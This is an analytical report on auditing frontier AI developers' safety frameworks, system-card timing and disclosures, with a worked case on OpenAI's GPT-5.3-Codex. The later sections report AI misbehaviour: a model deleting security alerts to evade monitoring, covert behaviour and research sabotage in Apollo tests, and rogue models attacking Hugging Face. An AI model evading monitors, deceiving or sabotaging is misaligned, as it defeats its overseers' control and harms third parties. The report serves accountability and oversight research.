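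Besides its argument that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, Anthropic gave practical reasons for the change. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards expected at higher levels, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining those safeguards loosely enough to guarantee compliance would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

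People disagree about whether the old promise was ever unconditional. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The employee also conceded that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

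In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic on the forum LessWrong replied that employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and that if it had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have said so. The footnote weakens this objection but doesn't fully answer it, because it covered one specific case and came with duties. Anthropic did not claim that the case had arisen, and instead used its general power to amend the policy.

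On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest frontier model. He said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Since version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic has stated that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down, but it doesn't show that the company was keeping a commitment unless Anthropic identifies the clause that required the delay.

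OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also changed the conditions for holding back a model. OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite let it release models it rated High once they had sufficient safeguards. It also let OpenAI adjust those safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without them, a change OpenAI listed in its changelog. The conditions for an adjustment included acknowledging it publicly and keeping OpenAI's safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

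In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk the model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. It also rewrote a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The threshold had covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate. It now covers a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially from "historical rates". Zhu points to the removal of the 2x figure, but the removal of "can" may matter more, since on a literal reading a model now crosses the threshold only after the acceleration has happened. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Its next revision, in April 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

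Meta was the most direct, reporting in its 2026 changelog that the measure for a High-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." The change is smaller than those labels suggest. Under the old text, Meta was already supposed to reduce the risk to moderate. Under the new text, it will deploy such a model only if it has strong evidence that its safeguards do this and can withstand attack. The changelog entry Zhu quotes gives no reason for the change.

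Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all base some decisions on what competitors do. To judge whether one of them should have held back a model, a checker may also need evidence about competitors' models and safeguards on the same date.

### xAI's revisions

Zhu found no changelog, post or other statement about xAI's four revisions between February 2025 and June 2026. The revisions contain 88 material changes, of which 43 weakened or removed a commitment, 23 strengthened one and 22 were additions. Of the changes to existing commitments, 65% weakened or removed one. That share is somewhat below the figure for all companies, so xAI stands out for its lack of explanation rather than for how often it weakened commitments.

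In August 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders red-team its safeguards. In June 2026 it dropped a numerical limit from its December 2025 framework, which had allowed deployment only if a model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The new text refers instead to criteria for deciding whether each risk is "acceptable". The old limit was lenient, but anyone could check a published score against it.

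Zhu had no account to compare xAI's changes with, so could not calculate a silent revision rate for the company. The 64% and 30% averages therefore exclude the developer that disclosed least. If all 88 of xAI's changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise from 64% to 71% (340 of 480) and the lenient rate from 30% to 43% (206 of 480). The June revision also came after California began requiring large developers to publish a justification for material changes. Zhu did not find one, but xAI may have published one, so a checker should ask the company before alleging a violation.

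### When a revision counts against a company

Weakening the text does not in itself make any of these revisions a breach. A company breaks a commitment by acting against it while it is in force, and frameworks allow amendments. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let the board approve changes proposed by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, after consulting the company's oversight trust. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers still regard version 3.0 as a broken commitment. They have reason to trust the next promise less, but Anthropic withdrew the commitment to pause before it fell due, unless the condition for a pause had already occurred.

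Promises about how to revise a framework are different because they apply as soon as the company revises it. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". Its two-sentence entry for version 3.0 describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement post. Anthropic could argue that the link makes the post part of the log. Even so, by Zhu's count, the company's account omitted 27 material changes entirely, so on a literal reading Anthropic did not keep this promise.

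Timing matters most when a company loosens a requirement just before it has to meet it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of its safety policy. The earlier standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to guard against. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. The policy's definition of a sophisticated insider includes anyone who can request even temporary access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

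Anthropic announced the change and called it a minor revision. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model barely affected the risk, since would-be weapon makers were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain its weights. That may be right, and a company preparing for a release may naturally discover that a rule is badly written. Opus 4 has to meet version 2.2, and the revision broke no promise. But a checker who wrote only "kept" would hide that Anthropic lowered the requirement eight days before the release. The record should include that change and the fact that Anthropic has not shown whether it could have met the earlier requirement.

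Meta's unannounced edit is a worse case of the same problem because the version number did not change. When the company released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, the text in force had the narrower scope. Anyone who had saved the February file and relied on the version number would have checked Llama 4 against wording that Meta had already replaced.

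## Checking model releases against system cards and dates

A checker who knows which framework applied still needs the dates on which the company released the model and published the system card. Subtracting the release date from the publication date gives the lag in days, which is positive if the card came late. The release date is hard to choose because companies release most large models in stages, and a card that is three weeks late for one stage can be two months early for another.

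### Building the timeline

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scoring of how much developers disclose, credited seven developers with describing the stages of a release. These can include use inside the company, access for trusted outside testers, trials on some users, availability in certain products or countries, and finally general availability. Six events matter most for checking a card:

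1. *First internal use.* California keeps developers' reports on internal use confidential, so outsiders usually have only what the company volunteers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers publish redacted versions, while conceding that outsiders would struggle to verify them.
2. *Limited or experimental preview.* The best record is usually the changelog for the company's API, the service through which programmers use its models.
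3. *Paid access.* The changelog often gives this date too, and the trade press can confirm it.
4. *General release.* The company's announcement gives the date. The checker should also note whether this is the same checkpoint (saved version of the model) as the preview.
5. *System card.* The date on the cover needs confirming with an archived capture, because a company that edits a card may replace the date.
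6. *Later edits to the card.* Each version should be saved, just as with frameworks.

Models with open weights need one more date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording hosted access, meaning use on the developer's servers, separately from the publication of the weights. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. A company can add safeguards to a hosted model or switch it off, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A card published between those two dates would be late for the first hosted users but in time for people who download the weights.

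Existing calendars of model releases save work, but their dates need checking. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper, contains a useful list of releases with primary sources, but it uses the preprint date for DeepSeek-V3. An error of a day or two matters little in most research, but here it can make a system card published on the day of release appear late.

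### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google's changelog shows that the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, as "a public experimental Gemini model". Developers could make up to 25 free requests a day. On April 4 Google opened a paid preview that allowed 2,000 requests a minute with no daily limit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025). The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) announced that the model was generally available on June 17.

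The card therefore came 22 days after the experimental release, 12 days after the paid preview and 62 days before general availability.

Tulsee Doshi of Google told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental", a stage meant for gathering feedback, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. After the card appeared, a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller report would follow "once per model family", according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025).

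That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had tested Gemini 2.5. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model. Under that definition, the delay was 22 days.

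In the White House commitments, as Fortune (2025) described them, Google pledged to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. Google called the March version "public" and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it would be hard to argue that the pledge didn't apply. But the pledge sets no deadline, so a delay of 22 days doesn't clearly break it. The stronger complaint is that in April Google gave no results from tests for dangerous capabilities, which the reports were supposed to cover as far as a company could responsibly disclose them.

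News coverage has the same ambiguity. Nolan writes that Google's longer report came out in late June, "months after the full version was released". That is right if "the full version" means the March release, but the report came out less than two weeks after general availability on June 17.

California has since settled much of this argument for the models its law covers. Under SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, whatever the company calls that stage of release. The law exempts access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue that a free experimental release qualifies, but that would be much harder to argue for a paid preview on which other businesses can build products. Google was still using the preview label in late June 2026,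 when its developer documentation, copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026), listed Gemini 3.1 Pro only as a preview.

### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2, 2025, for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. It published the system card 23 days later, on February 25, the same day it extended the tool to cheaper plans. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had finished its safety tests, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before the Pro launch, which would mean it delayed only the publication.

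OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released through its API on April 14, 2025. A spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI gave a fuller reason when the model reached ChatGPT that May. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that, according to the company, GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with the model and was not more intelligent than o3.

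If a company has tested a stronger model and found the risk acceptable, a weaker one probably adds little. But OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days after GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company could make that comparison when GPT-4.1 came out on April 14. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o below its danger thresholds, but it was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable. Kahn and Nolan point out that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those thresholds.

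Under SB 53, a model counts as "frontier" if the computing operations used to train it, including those spent on later modifications, exceed a set threshold, regardless of what the company calls it. A model above the threshold is therefore covered even if its developer has a more capable one. Outsiders may still be unable to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold, because developers often keep their training compute secret.

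xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. The web address of its card contains the date August 20, which gives a lag of 42 days, although a date in an address is weaker evidence than an archived capture. In July Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. For six weeks that statement was the main public sign of such tests. xAI revised its framework in August as well, so a checker should judge the July release against the earlier text.

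| Model | Event counted as the release | Release date (2025) | First card | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Free experimental version | March 25 | April 16 | 22 |
| | Paid preview | April 4 | April 16 | 12 |
| | General availability | June 17 | April 16 | −62 |
| Deep Research | Pro subscribers | February 2 | February 25 | 23 |
| | Cheaper paid plans | February 25 | February 25 | 0 |
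| GPT-4.1 | API | April 14 | None | Not applicable |
| o3 and o4-mini | Launch | April 16 | April 16 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | Launch | July 9 | August 20 | 42 |

A checker should record a missing card as "none". If the checker leaves such models out when averaging a company's lags, the company can lower its average by publishing no card instead of a late one.

### What to extract from a card

A company can publish a card on time but include very little in it. The checker should extract six things from the card, shown here for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card as Google had edited it by May 9, 2025.

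| Item | Gemini 2.5 Pro card, May 9 version |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint tested | Two: the March 25 experimental version and the May 6 preview |
| Framework tests run | Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cybersecurity, machine-learning research, deceptive alignment |
| Results against thresholds | No critical capability level reached; early-warning threshold reached for one cyber level |
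| Safeguards applied | Data filtering, safety training and product filters; after the cyber warning, more frequent testing and faster work on mitigations |
| Outside testers | Used for the weapons tests; not named, findings not given |
| Omitted | Results for the May 6 version in three of the four areas |

The checkpoint matters because a company may test one version and ship another. Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests on the May version. That version solved 22 of 48 challenges on the main benchmark and the March version solved 21, so on that evidence little had changed. Google wrote "N/A" for the other three areas and relied on its March results. The version that became generally available in June was a third one, dated June 5, so a card from May could not describe it. Settings can also change while the model name stays the same. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*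 (2026) lists reasoning effort, search, tools and memory as examples.

Google relies on earlier results because its framework sets early-warning thresholds well below critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model that stays under these thresholds is meant to give some assurance about the models that follow it. Google tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, not necessarily before every release. It wrote in the card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

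Gemini 2.5 crossed the warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google's summary of the results doesn't date the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether Google discovered this before or after the public got the model on March 25.

Comparing versions of a card can reveal changes in the reported results. Between April 16 and May 9, Google changed several scores for the same March version of the model. In April, it reported that the model broke text safety rules 3.6 points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, it reported a difference of 7.0 points. The reported improvement on image safety fell from 4.2 points to 0.8. Google said it had recalculated the results with better tests and that they were not comparable with those in earlier cards. Anyone quoting a score from this card therefore has to name the version of the card.

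Google also made a smaller edit that bears on the dispute. In April it wrote that evaluations and red-teaming "were held prior to release". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, then suggested that Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests. In May Google wrote that the evaluations and red-teaming "were conducted", without mentioning when. The change may be ordinary editing, since Google rewrote much of the passage, and it proves nothing about the tests. But the later card no longer includes the statement that testing took place before release, which would have answered Bankston.

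Developers publish some results long after the system card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers published 191 of 1,493 results on their models' social impacts (13%) after the model's release, including fairness results for GPT-3.5 that appeared a year and a half later. A checker should search later papers and reports before marking a result as missing.

### Telling "tested, not reported" from "no sign of testing"

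The checker can mark each risk in the framework as "result reported", "conclusion only", "tested but not reported" or "no sign of testing". The first Gemini card belongs under "tested but not reported". Google said it had carried out evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results from them, and it promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon".

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight companies had disclosed by November 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI gave measured results and methods for biological risks. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks with weapons of mass destruction, but disclosed neither the methods nor a classification. xAI published Grok 4's scores on biology, chemistry and hacking benchmarks without tying them to a level in its framework, and mentioned no tests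 of whether the model could automate AI research. The institute found no mention of tests for any of these risks from DeepSeek for R1, Zhipu AI for GLM-4.6 or Alibaba for Qwen3-Max.

"No sign of testing" describes the public record. Grok 4 would have earned that mark on its launch day, but Hendrycks's post and then the card would have changed it. A statement by an outside tester can also change the mark. Positive evidence that a company did *not* run a test usually comes from the company itself, as with Meta's admission about self-replication. The institute also records that Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, internally or through outsiders.

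Some gaps have legitimate reasons. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil a test. A company can follow that advice and still report that it ran the test and how the result compared with the threshold. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a required document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

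### How cards describe outside tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were the developers' own. The same few outside organizations recur across developers, and some receive funding from companies whose models they help evaluate. A checker should record this funding along with the tester's name, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

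System cards often don't name the outside evaluators who tested a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers frequently mention these evaluators only in general terms and disclose little about their methods. Google DeepMind often refers to outside testing without naming the testers, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have sometimes published more detail. Some testers, such as METR, publish their own accounts, which are the best available check on the developer's summary.

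The same researchers report that outside testers rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, and often have only days. Most testers can only send a model requests and read its answers. Several of the researchers work for organizations that perform or promote outside testing, so they have an interest in testers getting deeper access. They rely partly on their own experience where published evidence is lacking, which is hard to avoid when the contracts are confidential.

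"Tested by third parties" can also describe different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes testers who apply their own methods from testers who add capacity to the developer's team. Only the first group can reveal that the developer's method was flawed. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that reports on any outside test state who did it, its scope, its methods, what the testers could access, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

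By that standard, the May version of the Gemini card gave almost nothing beyond the scope. Google wrote that outsiders had tested for weapons risks but that it would "report solely on internal evaluations". Its own staff did not run open-ended tests on chemical weapons at the time, but the outside testers did cover chemistry, so the card left out information that the internal results could not replace.

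Independent repetition is even rarer. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 102,000 published results, not only from safety tests. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. A single score in a card, even an honest one, is therefore weak evidence that a model is just under a threshold.

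### Whether practice has improved since SB 53

The rules are clearly better now, since a large developer that repeated the Gemini lag could be fined. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to publish a transparency report, including the release date, with each new or substantially modified frontier model. But each developer explains in its own framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". A smaller company with a frontier model need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, not the risk summaries required of large developers.

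Evidence about practice is more mixed. Anthropic's cards grew from six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 to more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). California's SB 53 can't have caused most of that growth, because the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on the day the law was enacted, already ran to at least 148 pages.

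Cards have also begun to cover new subjects. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first from any developer to report how much a monitor gains from reading a model's written reasoning, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). But basic details are still missing. Reuel and colleagues looked at cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same kind of result. They found that developers supplied none of the minimum settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders supplied 16.6% of them.

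*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) found that most outside evaluators had still not had access to developers' live internal systems. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, but this doesn't guarantee that the public will see the findings.

Companies also release models in ways that complicate the dates. DeepSeek released V4 as a "Preview" on April 24, 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June and restored access to it on July 1, so the model's timeline needs entries for a withdrawal and a return. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before its technical report was out. That alone would not break California's law, which requires a different report, and a checker would first have to establish that the law covers Moonshot.

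Publishing a system card on time doesn't show that a company followed its safety framework. The Midas Project's accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, concerns the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required, not a missing card.

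## A worked case: GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for long coding tasks, and published its system card the same day. Within a week, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required, and of breaking SB 53 by doing so. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require those safeguards for this model.

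### The claim and the version in force

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, which includes automating whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets. But the model had passed the warning level on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, so the company could not rule this out and treated the model as High.

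Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, was in force. The disputed promise, restated with an actor, an act and a trigger, is that OpenAI will have safeguards against misalignment that meet its High standard before it uses a model with High cyber capability on a large scale inside the company. Misalignment here means that the model itself works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or disabling their monitoring.

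The trigger is internal use, although press coverage mostly tied the accusation to the public release. A company can use a model heavily for months before releasing it. OpenAI does not say in the card when internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex began or became large-scale, and the framework does not define "large-scale". Only OpenAI's conduct from January 1, 2026 onward counts under SB 53.

### The two texts

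| Point | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | GPT-5.3-Codex system card |
|---|---|---|
| What a High cyber rating requires | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment" | OpenAI is "activating the associated safeguards" |
| Where long-range autonomy comes in | In the column on risks: "in conjunction with" it, a model that can bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The column on safeguards does not mention it | OpenAI meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
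| How to show that a model lacks autonomy | Long-range autonomy evaluations | OpenAI lacks "robust evaluations and thresholding" for it and relies on proxies |
| How to show that the safeguards are good enough | A Safeguards Report, which the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews | OpenAI's internal monitoring would not be adequate for such a report |

In the framework, long-range autonomy means a model can carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

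OpenAI explained in a note on page 29 of the card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every High cyber model needed the safeguards when used internally. It promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

### Two readings of one table row

OpenAI's reading runs as follows:

1. The framework tells OpenAI to choose safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways in which a risk could come about.
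2. The only misalignment risk it lists for High cyber capability arises in conjunction with long-range autonomy.
3. GPT-5.3-Codex did not show long-range autonomy.
4. The misalignment risk was therefore not plausible for this model, and the safeguards were not due.

The critics' reading starts from the neighboring column:

1. The framework requires misalignment safeguards for a High cyber model in large-scale internal use, and sets no condition about autonomy.
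2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and used it internally on a large scale.
3. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring fell short of what a Safeguards Report needs, and did not point to other safeguards that met the standard.
4. OpenAI therefore did not do what its framework required.

OpenAI's first two premises are sound, since it does describe the selection of safeguards that way in the framework and calls the entries in the safeguards column "guidelines". But its conclusion is hard to reconcile with an appendix on misaligned models. The appendix lists claims OpenAI can use to show that it has met the requirement, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". If the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, no model could meet it that way, and the entry would be pointless. The more natural reading is that a High cyber rating triggers the requirement, which OpenAI can then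 meet by using evaluations to show that the model can't act autonomously. OpenAI also wrote the condition "for large-scale internal deployment" in the safeguards column, so it could have written one about long-range autonomy there too.

A different table in the framework gives some support to OpenAI's position. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High "in any of the Tracked Categories", which include biology. Read literally, the row would have required such a report for every model OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025. But it may apply only to models that have already shown long-range autonomy. A nearby row, on models that undermine safeguards, does seem to apply only once a model has shown that capability, because it refers to "the discovered capability".

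In April 2025, before anyone had a stake in this model, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarized the rule as the critics now do. It said that High cyber capability triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but ended that summary with the word "probably".

After the release, the Midas Project reported that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler had both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so Calvin has an interest in seeing the law enforced.

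The Midas Project also argues that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This argument is strong because OpenAI had noticed the problem by the time it finished the system card and was free to amend its framework. Instead, it used the card both to explain what the old text had meant and to report that it had complied with that text. If companies can do this routinely, a framework binds them only to what they later say they intended. OpenAI's best answer is that it wrote the framework and knows what it meant, and that OpenAI itself drew attention to the problem.

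No outside body settles such disagreements. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which decides under the framework whether a model is covered. Leadership also makes the final deployment decisions, though the board can reverse them.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Under OpenAI's reading, the company complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this autonomy, citing proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. In the card, OpenAI names only one proxy, TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and gives no score or pass mark for it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not definitively show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing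 tasks autonomously.

The card also reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. In one simulation, the model triggered security alerts, found a key left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. Attacking the network was its assigned task, so this does not show that it would act against OpenAI, but getting past monitoring is the ability the framework is meant to guard against.

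However, the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in its test of multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's evaluations, the model often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, so it is still some way from running a long operation by itself. It also failed the hardest of OpenAI's own scenarios for evading defenses.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but nonzero rates of covert behavior in GPT-5.3-Codex. The model also scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, while GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.66. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of these. However, Apollo's tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide sabotage under realistic monitoring.

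The weakest part of OpenAI's case is that it used two standards of proof. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of it, while admitting that it had no robust way to measure it. The two capabilities also overlap. OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate an attack from start to finish, and the framework's example of long-range autonomy is carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. Long-range autonomy requires more, including tricking people when an attack needs it, so a model could have High cyber capability without it. But OpenAI's evidence is too thin to show that this was true of GPT-5.3-Codex.

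### What California would have to prove

Going by the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, the attorney general would have to show at least five things to prove that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework:

1. OpenAI is a large frontier developer and GPT-5.3-Codex a frontier model, which depends on revenue and on training compute. OpenAI does not give the compute in the card.
2. The Preparedness Framework was the framework OpenAI had to follow under the law in early 2026. OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for legal requirements, until May 28. OpenAI said then that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and it might argue that the disputed clause is one of them. But SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight, which is the subject of the clause.
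3. The clause applied to a High cyber model whether or not it had long-range autonomy, or else GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.
4. OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale after the law took effect.
5. Safeguards of the required standard were missing at that time.

OpenAI has conceded part of the fifth point. Its monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed the model's actions after they happened and could not stop them. The framework lists asynchronous review among the measures that could count toward the standard, but OpenAI judged its own system inadequate. The state would still have to rule out other safeguards, such as restricted permissions.

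The state would not have to show that anyone was harmed. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so one model used for two months might be one violation or several. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

SB 53's good-faith defense covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework can still be liable for failing to follow it, though a court might treat an honest mistake as less severe. The defense would matter if the state sued over OpenAI's statement that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which could mislead a reader who stopped at the introduction. OpenAI could answer that it disclosed the limits of its safeguards later in the same card, which is good evidence of good faith. It would also have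 to show that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

If the note on page 29 materially changed the framework, rather than only clarifying it, OpenAI was legally required to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days, by March 7. OpenAI's promise to fix the wording in future versions suggests that it did not regard the note as an amendment. In that case, the April 2025 wording still applied.

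### From February to December 2026

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California has not since announced a case specifically about GPT-5.3-Codex, but later events have brought the same clause back into dispute.

The July attack on Hugging Face involved two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and an unreleased one. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of coordinated agents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked "where are the safeguards now", according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. If Johnston is right about their autonomy, OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards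 for large-scale internal use of those models even under its own reading of the framework. The attack is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was an earlier model.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced monitoring for misalignment across all uses of its Astra model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Unlike the system described in February, these monitors can trigger a response that interrupts the model. Later that month, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A new version could settle what the clause requires of future models, but not what it required of GPT-5.3-Codex.

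California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In announcing it, the state said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit's caption cites California's unfair-competition law but not SB 53, though an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

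### The verdict

Nothing in the public record supports "kept", because OpenAI argues that the safeguards were not required, not that it had them. "Not triggered" depends on a condition that OpenAI did not write into the safeguards column and on a finding about autonomy that outsiders can't check. "Broken" fits the text best, but only if internal use was large-scale. It probably was, since OpenAI described a "large-scale monitoring system" covering all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, but OpenAI gave no figures. The entry should therefore read "not verifiable from public evidence, probably broken". It should not record a violation of SB 53, because the state would also have to prove the points about compute and the framework's legal status.

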